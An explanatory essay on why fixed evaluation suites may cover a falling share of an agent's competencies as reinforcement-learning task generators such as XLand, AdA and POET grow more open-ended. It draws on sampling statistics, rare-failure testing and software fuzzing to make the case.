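# Why fixed evaluation suites cover less as task generators grow more open-ended

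## What are task generators and fixed evaluation suites, and what does coverage mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks actions, and occasionally receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers used to train an agent on one game and report how well it played that game. Many agents now learn from tasks that a program generates during training, far more than anyone could check, but researchers still evaluate these agents on a modest list of test tasks chosen beforehand. Such a list may cover less and less of what the agent has learned. However, the agent may need only a few skills for most tasks, in which case a modest list is enough.

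### Tasks and the programs that make them

A task is one problem set to an agent, made up of a starting world, a goal and any other players (co-players). *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D playground built on this definition. One of its examples shows why the definition includes all three parts, because the behaviour that earns the reward changes with the world and the co-player even though the goal stays the same. The agent's goal is to hold a purple sphere or a yellow sphere. If both are visible in an open room, it only needs to walk to the nearer one. If the only visible sphere is out of reach on a higher floor, the agent may have to move another object to get up there. If a co-player grabs the purple sphere and runs, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player attacks on sight, the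 agent had better hide or strike first.

A task generator is a program or process that produces tasks, and its task space is every task it could produce. The simplest generators sample tasks from a set of rules. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a single number, the seed, determines the whole level. Other generators mutate existing tasks. When several agents learn in one world, their behaviour also generates tasks, because each agent faces a new problem whenever the others change.

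A process is open-ended if it keeps producing tasks that are new and still learnable, with no planned end. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this formally using an observer who watches a sequence of products and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t. The sequence is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), so an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict. It is learnable if a longer history improves prediction, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. For example, random noise on a television stops being novel once the observer has learned its statistics, while a television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels isn't learnable.

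Few systems meet this standard for long. AdA, an agent trained on a successor to XLand, keeps showing a human observer new things for about a month of training. Novelty then starts to level off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to limits in the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's network. So a generator can be more or less open-ended, and it can stop being open-ended over time.

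### From the training game to unseen games

A fixed evaluation suite is a set of test tasks that researchers choose once and then use unchanged for successive agents. These are now mostly held-out tasks, which the agent is never trained on. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training before it is scored.

Reinforcement learning was slow to adopt testing on held-out tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned Atari 2600 games into a testbed. Its learning agents trained on a game for 5,000 episodes, then played 500 more episodes of the same game with learning switched off, and their score was the average over those 500. The paper tuned its methods on five games and set 50 others apart, but an agent still trained on each of the 50 before its score there counted. This guarded against learning methods that happened to suit the five tuning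 games, and one method did reasonably well on those games but much worse on the rest. However, an agent could still score well by memorising its way through a single game. In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues had proposed training and testing on several environments sampled from a distribution, according to *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), but *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) still described training and testing on the same environments as customary.

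That second paper introduced CoinRun, a platform game with separately generated training and test levels, and OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) extended the idea to 16 games. Both tested agents on unseen levels of a familiar game. XLand went further by testing agents on whole games, including their goals, that were absent from training.

How demanding a held-out test is depends partly on how much the experimenter can control. If the experimenter controls only the seed, and the agent trains on all but a few levels, the held-out levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test that does little beyond ruling out memorisation, but they would still make it the field's minimum standard. A generator that lets the experimenter set each feature directly allows stricter tests. The test values can lie inside or outside the training range,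 or they can be values the agent has seen separately but never together. For example, an agent trained on red cubes and blue spheres could be tested on a blue cube. Unseen combinations matter most here because task spaces become enormous when features are combined.

In a hypothetical generator, each task has ten features, such as the floor plan, the lighting, the object to fetch, the obstacle in the way and the opponent's habits. The generator picks one of four values for each feature, independently and with equal odds, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible tasks. The fixed evaluation suite is 500 of these tasks, drawn at random once and then kept.

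### Three senses of coverage

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a study of tests for language-model agents that operate software tools, identifies three qualities a benchmark needs: validity, difficulty and coverage. It describes coverage as the least examined of the three and finds no clear way to measure it. Coverage is hard to measure partly because the word has several meanings, and a suite can do well on one of them and badly on another.

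Task coverage is the share of the task space that appears in the suite. Measuring it requires only counting tasks. Under this measure, two tasks that differ only in the colour of a wall are as distinct as two tasks that have nothing in common.

Probability coverage is the share of the generator's output that belongs to kinds of task found in the suite. If those kinds together make up 90% of what the generator produces, the suite's probability coverage is 90%, however few tests it has. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Ecologists call it sample coverage and use it to judge how much of an animal community their catch represents.

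A competency is an ability that lets the agent succeed on a group of tasks and that it could have or lack independently of its other abilities. Competency coverage is the share of the agent's competencies that at least one test would reveal.

An example from insect ecology in *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* shows how much these kinds of coverage can differ. Three common species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of the individuals in a community, and a hundred rare species make up 0.05% each. A sample with one insect of each common species covers 95% of the individuals but only 3 of the 103 species, or about 3%. The same arithmetic applies to tasks if each species stands for a kind of task that needs its own competency, and the agent has all of those competencies. A suite with one test of each common kind then has a probability coverage of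 95% and a competency coverage of about 3%. If each kind contains thousands of variants, the suite's task coverage is close to zero.

A suite with low task coverage can also test everything an agent can do. If a generator produces a million mazes that can all be solved by keeping one hand on the wall, and an agent has learned only that trick, then a single maze is a complete test of the agent's abilities, even though its task coverage is one in a million.

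Which sense matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual score as an average over a set of problems M, in which each problem μ counts in proportion to its probability p(μ):

Φ = Σ p(μ) · (expected result on μ)

An agent that passes every common kind in the insect example and fails every rare one scores 0.95. That score is informative for someone who will use the agent on tasks that arrive in the same proportions, and probability coverage is the right concern for them. But the score is almost no help in finding out what the agent can do, which someone may want to know because a rare ability could be dangerous or because the proportions may shift.

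Probability coverage also has the practical advantage that testers can estimate it from the sample they already have. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how Marcel Böhme applied the ecologists' methods to software, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test input as a catch. A formula by Turing and his colleague I. J. Good then estimates the chance that the next input will show a new kind of behaviour as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far. The total number of kinds is much harder to estimate, because the sample contains no examples of the kinds it missed.

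Competency coverage has that difficulty and a worse one, because nobody observes a competency directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how a system did on a test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure the hidden factors that make systems do better or worse. Inferring a hidden factor from a score requires assumptions. For example, an agent that passes the task of holding a purple sphere or a yellow one may be able to reach only one of them, and an agent that fails a task needing both memory and climbing may lack either. The number of competencies also depends on how finely one divides them, so a critic could make any suite look bad by dividing them finely enough. The requirement that an agent could have one ability without the other is meant to prevent this. It makes the count depend on which abilities actual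 agents can have separately, though few experiments test this directly.

In practice, people measure coverage by some visible feature of the tasks. Keren and colleagues use the ordered list of tools that a correct solution calls, so two airline-booking requests in different words count as the same if they need the same tools in the same order. They sampled many plausible tool sequences, built tasks around a varied selection and compared the result with an existing benchmark, τ²-Bench. The new tasks more than doubled the number of distinct tool combinations. Gemini-3-Flash, a model that had scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the old tasks, scored between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. However, the same procedure also made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative and put misleading records in the database. The comparison therefore shows that the old scores overstated what the model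 could do with harder requests in the same three domains, but not how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar tool combinations.

### The argument and the counterargument

The case against fixed suites has four premises.

1. Features combine, so tasks multiply.
2. The generator changes as the agent learns.
3. Agents create tasks for one another.
4. New tasks call for new competencies.

Therefore a fixed suite covers a falling share of the agent's competencies.

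Premise 1 follows from arithmetic, since adding one four-valued feature to a generator multiplies its task space by four. Premise 2 describes generators that respond to the learner, as XLand's does when it adjusts the training tasks to the agent's current performance. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) illustrate premise 3 in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* with a game in which a lone player has to surround as much territory as possible with black stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The best solution is to line the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. If a second player is added with white stones and the same aim, the game becomes something like Go, and every improvement by one player creates a new problem for the other. They call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

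Each of these three premises gives an alternative source of new tasks, so refuting one does not refute the argument. But they establish only that task coverage falls. Premise 4 has to extend the argument from tasks to competencies, and it needs a stronger reading than its wording suggests. A fixed suite can reveal abilities that no agent had when the suite was written, since a later agent may pass a test that every early agent failed. Suppose a suite reveals 40 of an agent's 50 competencies, or 80%, and the agent then acquires 50 more. If the suite reveals 45 of the new ones, coverage rises to 85%, but if it reveals only 5, coverage drops to 45%. Coverage falls only when the suite reveals a smaller fraction of the new competencies than of the old. The agent must also learn what the new tasks call for, which generating them does not guarantee.

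Other researchers have reached versions of this conclusion without this framework. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) argue in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* that relying on fixed, hand-made benchmarks limits how much of a model's range testers can capture. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that one round of testing cannot establish the safety of an open-ended system, and that benchmarks should change along with the system. They define the failure they fear as an output below a risk threshold followed by a later one above it. This definition describes how an early test could mislead, but not how often early tests do.

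The counterargument to premise 4 is that although tasks multiply without limit, new ones mostly reuse a few skills in new arrangements, so a suite that exercises those skills stays informative. In his advice on choosing test problems, Hernández-Orallo reasons that if two problems are very similar, testing one can "fill the gap" left by the other, and the tester may count the probability of both as covered. He gives the example of 300 exercises sorted into five clusters, where testing ten from each cluster is enough to cover them all. He acknowledges a weakness, which is that somebody has to supply the measure of similarity. A measure based on the wording of goals would fail for the sphere tasks in XLand, where identically worded goals required walking, climbing or hiding.

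The definition of open-endedness does not settle the question either. Novelty means that later tasks are harder to predict, but a task can be hard to predict without requiring a new ability. Learnability means that earlier tasks help an observer predict later ones. This fits fairly well with the idea of shared skills, but predicting a task is not the same as solving it.

So the evidence has to come from agents and their scores, and different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Counts of task spaces like XLand's bear on premise 1. So do the covering arrays of software testing, which are test sets in which every combination of values of any t features appears at least once. They show how much a small suite can cover as combinations multiply. Systems such as POET, which mutates obstacle courses while simulated walkers learn to cross them, bear on premise 2. The evidence for premise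 3 comes from experiments in which teams of agents play hide-and-seek, and from the theory of coevolution, which addresses how many tests it takes to draw every distinction among a given group of agents. The evidence for premise 4 comes from transfer experiments, which measure whether learning one task brings success on another, and from studies of whether scores on many tests rise and fall together. AdA doesn't fully support either side. According to Hughes and colleagues, it kept gaining abilities across an ever wider set of held-out environments that required increasingly complex skills, as premise 4 would lead one to expect, until the novelty began to run out.

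## How much of a combinatorial task space can a fixed suite sample, and does the share matter?

Premise 1, that features combine and so tasks multiply, is the easiest part of the argument to quantify. In the hypothetical generator with ten four-valued features, a suite of 500 tests contains 0.048% of the 1,048,576 possible tasks. Adding two more four-valued features multiplies the task space by 16 and cuts the suite's share to 0.003%. Actual generators have task spaces so large that the share is practically zero. It is less clear whether this matters. A pollster who interviews 1,000 voters learns about as much in a large country as in a small one, and the same statistics apply to an agent's average score, though not to everything a tester might want to know.

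### Counting XLand's tasks

Stooke and colleagues count XLand's worlds and its games separately, a game being one goal for each player.

A world's floor plan is a grid of tiles at six possible heights, joined by ramps. The paper counts a plan as usable only if at least half its area forms one region where a player can get from any point to any other. No simple formula gives the number of usable plans, so the paper estimates a lower bound by simulation. Taking every other tile of a 9-by-9 grid leaves a coarse 5-by-5 grid, whose 25 tiles can have 6²⁵ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ arrangements of heights. In a random sample of 200,000 coarse grids, about 0.07% were fully connected. Each connected coarse grid extends to at least one usable 9-by-9 plan once ramps and floor fill the gaps, so the estimated lower bound is about 2 × 10¹⁶ usable plans. The paper reports more than 10¹⁶ after correcting for the eight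 symmetries of a square, but dividing by eight gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because the upper bound in the same appendix works out to about 10¹⁴⁰.

Games are easier to count because their goals follow a strict grammar. The basic unit is a predicate, a statement about the world that is true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". Four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) between nine objects, two players and five floor colours give 212 predicates, and each has a negated form. An option is a list of predicates that must all be true at once. A goal is a list of options, any one of which earns the reward. A player's goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Hide-and-seek needs only one predicate per player. The seeker's goal is to see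 the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen.

With 200 predicates and three options of three predicates each, there are 200⁹ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ ways to write down a goal. Many of these are the same goal in different words. "See a purple sphere or don't see a purple sphere" is always true, and so is "hold a yellow cube or don't hold a yellow cube". Stooke and colleagues therefore count distinct reward rules, and prove bounds on the number of games N:

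(1/n!) · [ (1/o!) · ∏ᵢ₌₁ᵒ C(a/2 − i·c, c) · 2ᶜ ]ⁿ ≤ N ≤ C(a, c)ⁿᵒ

In these bounds, a is the number of predicates, c the number in each option, o the number of options in each goal, n the number of players, and C(x, y) the number of ways to choose y things from x. In the lower bound, each option takes c predicates, each either plain or negated, which gives the factor 2ᶜ. Subtracting i·c keeps options from sharing predicates, which rules out the most common way for two differently worded goals to be equivalent. Dividing by o! and n! removes reorderings of options and players. The upper bound omits these precautions. The lower bound also assumes that a player could make each un-negated predicate true independently of the others.

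For a = 200, c = 3, o = 3 and n = 2, the paper reports more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The printed formula gives between 2 × 10³⁴ and 5 × 10³⁶ for these values, so the published figure exceeds the theorem's upper limit. This is probably because the figure and the formula define a differently. The paper's list of 212 predicates leaves out negations, but the a/2 in the formula only makes sense if a includes them. With a = 400, the lower bound is about 10⁴⁰, so the published figure is correct, though well below this bound.

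Some of these games differ in ways that hardly matter. Stooke and colleagues assume that an object's colour has a negligible effect on difficulty. Each of the three shapes can swap its three colours in six ways, so up to 6³ = 216 games may differ only in colour. Merging them reduces the total by a little over two of its more than thirty orders of magnitude. Stooke and colleagues treated recoloured games as the same when they separated training games from test games, rejecting any training game that matched a test game after recolouring.

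Based on the published figures, pairing every 9-by-9 floor plan with every two-player game gives about 10⁵³ combinations, not counting object placements or the choice of co-player. Co-players can't be meaningfully counted, since every newly trained agent adds another.

### How the designers chose their tests

XLand's main test set has 1,678 world-game pairs, each played with seven co-players, for 11,746 tasks in all. Stooke and colleagues did not simply draw these at random, because they expected a random sample of a few thousand tasks to badly underrepresent the variety of the space.

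They found evidence for this in games. They measure a game's competitiveness as the fraction of situations in which some player earns no reward, out of those in which at least one player does. They also measure balance, which is roughly whether the rules favour one side. When they generated 1,000 games at random, values at the extremes never appeared, and the two measures were so closely correlated that no game was both fully competitive and fully balanced, although a simple version of Capture the Flag is both. A fully competitive game needs two goals that no situation satisfies at once, so every option in one goal has to contradict every option in the other, which almost never happens when goals are drawn at random.

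So they used a search procedure to build games with chosen levels of competitiveness and balance. It started from a random game and repeatedly made small edits, such as negating a predicate or copying an option from the other player's goal, to bring the game closer to those levels. They divided the range of both measures into buckets with the same number of games in each, and split each bucket evenly across the different numbers of options and predicates. They also limited goals to three options of three predicates, so that people could understand them, and discarded games in which every policy is equally good.

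Most of the test worlds came from a separate process that had evolved increasingly difficult floor plans while an agent learned to find an object in them. Sampling evenly over the history of that process gave a range from simple to complicated. The test set also included worlds with central islands and door-like bottlenecks, which the process rarely produced. The seven co-players included one that never moves, one that acts at random, and several agents trained on simpler versions of the tasks.

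Finally, they wrote 42 tasks by hand, including Hide and Seek, King of the Hill and one in which the agent must stop a ball from rolling down a slope onto a coloured floor. Many of these would be extremely rare in a sample from the main test set, or lie outside its distribution.

This design, called stratified sampling, makes better use of 1,678 pairs than random drawing would if the designers picked the right features to stratify on. They could measure competitiveness, so they can guarantee that the suite contains fully competitive games. They had no measure of, say, whether a task requires using an object as a tool, so the suite includes such tasks only if they were drawn by chance or written by hand. Stratifying also changes what the average score means. If each bucket counts equally, the average describes an agent's performance across buckets. Estimating the success rate on the generator's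 ordinary output requires weighting each bucket by how often the generator produces tasks in it, which would give fully competitive games almost no weight.

In XLand's successor, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) replaced the "or" lists with production rules, which make certain objects vanish and others appear when a condition becomes true. An agent might have to bring a yellow sphere near a black cube to create the object its goal requires, and some of the rules may be hidden from it. The team estimated that goals and rules can be combined in at least 10⁴⁰ ways, assuming at most five rules and 20 objects in a scene. Varying the world would multiply that number further. The team drew a pool of up to 25 billion tasks to train its agent, AdA, and tested it on 1,000 tasks from the same distribution, with floor plans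 and games that AdA had not trained on.

| Generator | Possible tasks | Sampled tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, 10 features | 1,048,576 | 500 | 0.048% |
| Hypothetical, 12 features | 16,777,216 | 500 | 0.003% |
| XLand | about 10⁵³ world-game pairs | 1,678 pairs | about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| XLand 2.0 (AdA) | at least 10⁴⁰ | 1,000 | at most 10⁻³⁷ |

Because the 1,000 tests are a plain random sample, their results directly measure AdA's performance on the generator's usual output, and the Adaptive Agents Team acknowledge that they measure nothing beyond it. The team wrote 58 further tasks by hand, 30 for a single agent and 28 for two. Human players could solve one of these, Spacer Tool, which requires using one object to move another, but AdA could not. This situation is extremely rare in XLand, so 1,000 random tests might easily have contained none.

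### Why the average score doesn't depend on the size of the space

The usual reply to figures like 10⁻³⁷ is that nobody needs to test a noticeable share of a population in order to estimate an average over it. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 makes this exact. Suppose a tester draws n tasks independently from the generator and gives each result a score between 0 and 1. Then the chance that the sample average differs from the true average by ε or more is at most

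2 · exp(−2nε²)

The number of possible tasks doesn't appear in this formula, so the same sample size is enough for a generator with a million tasks and for one with 10⁵³. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(40) / (2ε²). For a margin of two percentage points (ε = 0.02), n is about 4,600 tasks. This figure is conservative because the bound holds for every possible distribution of scores. The usual approximation for pass-or-fail results gives only about 2,400.

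By the same formula, the 500 tests of the hypothetical suite estimate the success rate to within 6.1 points, and AdA's 1,000 tests would estimate it to within 4.3 points if each task were scored as a pass or a fail. The number of tasks needed grows slowly with the number of agents tested on them. A tester needs about 10,400 tasks to have 95% confidence that the averages of 100 agents are all within two points of their true values. These estimates hold only if nobody used the results to train or select the agents. XLand's designers protected their test set from such use by steering training with a separate validation set of 2,900 world-game pairs.

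So premise 1 alone isn't enough to support the argument, because a few thousand tests can measure an agent's average success on a vast task space. But the inequality requires two conditions that fixed suites often fail to meet.

One condition for this margin of error is that the tests are independent. XLand's 11,746 tasks would give a margin of 1.3 points if they were, but they come in groups of seven that share a world and a game. An agent that can't find its way around a particular world will probably fail there with any co-player. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.5, the 11,746 tasks count as about 2,900 independent ones. If all seven results always agree, they count as 1,678 and the margin is 3.3 points, which is still useful. The co-players are a more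 serious limitation, because there are only seven and the designers chose them by hand. The suite gives no statistical guarantee about an eighth co-player who behaves differently, however many worlds and games it contains.

The other condition is that the tests come from the distribution the tester wants to know about. A fixed suite can stop meeting this condition when the generator changes. Suppose the designers of the hypothetical generator add two features, wind and a time limit, after the suite of 500 is built. Every test in the suite then has no wind and no time limit, so all 500 lie in one sixteenth of the new space. An agent that passes 90% of them could have a success rate over the whole new space as low as 0.9/16 ≈ 5.6%, if it always fails when either feature takes a new value, or as high as (0.9 + 15)/16 ≈ 99.4%, if it always succeeds then. (These figures leave out the sampling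 error of about six points on the 90%.) A fresh sample of 500 from the enlarged generator would have the same 6.1-point margin as before.

The size of a task space therefore doesn't make an estimated average less accurate, but the estimate can become badly wrong if the space grows after the suite is drawn. How wrong depends on how well success in still air carries over to wind, and we can't learn that by counting tasks.

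### What a clean record leaves open

Even an accurate average can hide the complete lack of a rare ability, as in the insect example. This is partly why Stooke and colleagues reported performance percentiles instead.

The best result an agent can get on a suite is to pass every task. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can reasonably exclude any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 500 successes, the tester can exclude failure rates above about 0.6%.

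| Independent tests | Margin on the average, 95% confidence | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 1,678 | 3.3 points | 0.18% |
| 4,612 | 2.0 points | 0.065% |
| 11,746 | 1.3 points | 0.026% |
| 330,000 | 0.2 points | 0.0009% |

Like the average, the 3/n limit on the failure rate doesn't depend on the size of the space, but the number of failing tasks it allows does. A failure rate of 0.6% means about 6,300 failing tasks in the generator with ten features and about 100,000 in the generator with twelve. A fresh sample of 500 successes would be equally compatible with either number. The difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the proportion of failures, but it does matter to someone who wants to find and fix each distinct cause of failure, if the additional failing tasks have additional causes.

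Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how poorly random testing can detect failures in actual agents. In one of their two test cases, they trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing. Each episode began in a random standing posture, and a fall counted as a catastrophic failure. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, while training had taken fewer than 300,000. A team that ran as many episodes in testing as in training could therefore see no falls and conclude that the agent never falls.

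The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Uesato and colleagues also took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training and tested them at random to find the most reliable. By the end, 36 had not fallen once. The versions differed in how often they would fall, but the tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

They searched for failures instead. Early versions of an agent fail far more often than the finished one, so the training data contain many starting conditions that led to a fall. They trained a neural network on these data to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. To test the finished agent, they drew a large batch of random starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median humanoid agent fell after about 33 episodes. Across the five agents, the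 median improvement over random testing was a factor of 3,100. For agents driving a simulated car, where failure meant hitting a wall, it was a factor of 198. The gain is smaller when measured in hours, because the network takes time to train. Finding a humanoid failure took an expected 77 hours with random testing and about 76 minutes with the search, including 70 minutes to train the network.

Searching this way needn't give up the estimate of the overall failure rate. If the tester runs risky starting conditions more often than the generator would produce them, each result can count for correspondingly less:

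p̂ = (1/n) · Σ wₜ · cₜ, with wₜ = (generator's probability of condition t) / (tester's probability of condition t)

where cₜ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This estimate is correct on average for any choice of tester's probabilities, as long as they don't exclude a condition where failure is possible. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. Reweighting of the same kind would turn the bucket scores of a stratified suite like XLand's into an estimate for the generator's ordinary output.

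The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its predecessors' failures, and Uesato and colleagues say it won't work otherwise. In one comparison, instead of training a network, they reran the starting conditions that had caused falls during training, which is close to keeping a fixed suite. This often took far fewer episodes than random testing. But one of the five humanoid agents passed all of those cases and could still fall, because it had learned to handle those particular postures without becoming fully reliable. Finding a fall then required random search, which took an expected 220,000 episodes.

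These experiments concern failures at a single task with varied starting conditions, so they understate the difficulty for a generator with many kinds of task. The same arithmetic applies to rare abilities. If only one task in 110,000 lets an agent show some ability, a random suite of 1,000 tests has less than a 1% chance of including such a task. A rare ability is also harder to search for than a fall, because a tester can recognise a fall on sight but has to know which ability to look for.

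### Kinds of task that the suite has never met

A tester might instead ask what share of the generator's output belongs to kinds missing from the suite. This share is one minus the probability coverage, and the Good–Turing formula estimates it as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among n tests.

The number of kinds that appear exactly once in a sample can be used to estimate the chance that another test would be of a new kind. Suppose a kind makes up a share p of the generator's output. The chance that it first appears on the nth test is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it appears exactly once in n tests is n times as large, because the single appearance could be at any of n positions. If we add these chances over all kinds, however many there are, we find that the expected number of kinds seen once, divided by n, equals the chance that the nth test is of a new kind.

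Suppose the tester sorts the hypothetical suite's 500 tests into 40 kinds, 10 of which appear only once. The chance that the next task is of an unseen kind is then about 10/500 = 2%, so the suite's probability coverage is about 98%. These figures depend on what counts as a kind. If every distinct task is its own kind, the 500 tests will almost certainly all be different, so f₁/n is 500/500 and the formula correctly predicts that practically every new task will be missing from the suite. Sorting tasks by the abilities they require gives a far more useful figure, if the sorting is right.

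A tester who knows that a suite's probability coverage is 98% still knows very little about how many kinds remain unseen. Two generators might each draw 98% of their output from 30 common kinds, with the other 2% split equally among 2,000 rare kinds in the first generator and 2 million in the second. Out of 500 tests, about 10 will land in that 2% in either case, and they will nearly always be of different kinds. The tester therefore sees 30 common kinds and about 10 singletons from both generators and can't tell them apart. If each kind needs its own competency and the agent has them all, the suite's competency coverage is about 2% for the first generator and 0.002% for the second.

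Statisticians can estimate the number of unseen kinds, but without further assumptions they can only estimate a minimum. From these 10 singletons, a standard estimator devised by the ecologist Anne Chao gives about 45 unseen kinds, when the truth is 1,990 or nearly 2 million. An upper limit requires an assumption about how rare a kind can be. If every kind made up at least a thousandth of the output, there could be at most 1,000 kinds, and about 9,900 independent tests would include all of them with 95% confidence. Without such an assumption, the number of kinds is limited only by the number of tasks. The size of the task space therefore matters here, because each new feature raises that limit, though not necessarily the number of kinds.

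Software testers had this problem before designers of agents did. A fuzzer feeds a program endless generated inputs to try to make it misbehave, and a week without a crash doesn't prove that no crash is possible. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the species analogy to this problem. If no input has exposed an error so far, one that does must show new behaviour, such as a new path through the code. The chance that the next input shows new behaviour is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error. *Assurances in Software Testing* presents this limit as a way to quantify the remaining risk after a test campaign that has found nothing.

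Estimating the total number of behaviours requires a stronger assumption. Böhme assumes that the rare behaviours a tester has seen are a guide to those still unseen, which is false in the example with 2 million kinds. Reading the code doesn't settle the total either. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues note in *Reachable Coverage* that no general method can decide whether an input can reach a given piece of code, and that a precise and efficient method would amount to solving software verification. Estimating the total is even harder for agents, because testers don't even have a list of candidate competencies to check.

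Later work found that f₁/n can be too high or too low. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) showed that it can be far too high when one test reveals many linked things at once. In their example, the hundredth run of a program enters a rarely used branch and runs about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They therefore count the tests that contain at least one singleton, rather than the singletons. Only 3 of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth. The same correction makes sense for agents, because a single XLand task may require climbing, memory and avoiding an opponent, and counting each as a separate discovery would exaggerate how much is left to find.

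Underestimating the remaining risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. When an input reaches new code, most popular fuzzers keep it and generate variations on it, so the tests are no longer independent draws from one distribution. In 2018, Böhme ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the ecologists' estimators still held up reasonably well. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators built for non-adaptive fuzzers systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer adapts, because the chance of hitting a particular error rises as the fuzzer gets closer to it. If an engineer stops when the estimate falls below an acceptable level, the actual risk may take a campaign orders of magnitude longer to fall that far. The paper proposes estimators that account for this change.

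XLand and AdA similarly adapt their training tasks to the agent's current ability, so applying f₁/n to the stream of training tasks would risk the same mistake. Drawing a suite at random beforehand avoids this, but the estimate then describes only the generator the tester drew it from.

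## What happens to a fixed suite when the environments evolve with the agent?

Premise 2, that the generator changes as the agent learns, covers two situations. XLand and AdA draw tasks from a fixed space, though training moves from one part of it to another. A random suite therefore remains a fair sample of the whole space. POET keeps generating new obstacle courses, and which ones it generates depends on what its agents have already learned, so a tester has no complete space to sample at the start.

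### Training that drifts across a fixed space

At any moment, most tasks in AdA's pool are too easy or too hard for it to learn from. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares two ways of choosing tasks of suitable difficulty.

AdA's no-op filtering, named for a control policy that does nothing, adapts a method from XLand. In XLand, the control policy acts at random. The agent and the control policy each play a candidate task ten times, and the task enters training only if the agent rarely scores high, the agent usually beats the control policy, and the control policy does badly. In one illustrative setting, on a scale from 0 to 900, the agent must never score above 450 and must beat the control policy by at least 2 in all ten episodes. The thresholds change during training because Stooke and colleagues train several agents at once, copy the settings of the more successful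 ones and vary them slightly.

Prioritised level replay estimates the agent's regret on a task, which is how far its score falls short of the best achievable. The method keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. The agent sometimes trains on a task from the archive and otherwise tries a new one from the pool. The new task replaces the archive's lowest-ranked task if its estimated regret is higher. Once the agent masters a task, its regret is low, so it drops out of the archive.

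Agents trained with either method did much better than an agent trained on uniformly sampled tasks, and replay did best. Both methods moved from simpler tasks to more complex ones, although neither directly optimizes for complexity. XLand's training changed similarly. From the third generation of agents onward, co-players became stronger, games became more competitive and offered fewer options, and agents had to change more of the starting situation to earn any reward.

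A suite drawn at the start can therefore say little about the tasks that fill late training. Suppose 2% of the tasks in the hypothetical generator are hard, so about 10 of the suite's 500 tests are hard. Late in training, hard tasks make up 80% of what the agent practises. The tester can reweight the results as in the previous section, giving each hard test a weight w of 0.80/0.02 = 40 and every other test a weight of 0.20/0.98 ≈ 0.2. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted tests that such a sample is worth:

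n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² ≈ 500² / 16,020 ≈ 16

So the 500 tests measure performance on the late training tasks about as precisely as 16 tests drawn from late training would.

This is a loss of precision that matters only to someone who wants to know about those tasks in particular. The suite still estimates the agent's success rate on the generator's ordinary output as well as before. Training also doesn't necessarily move steadily away from the suite. Both methods start with simpler tasks, so a random sample of the pool may be harder than the tasks in early training and easier than those in late training.

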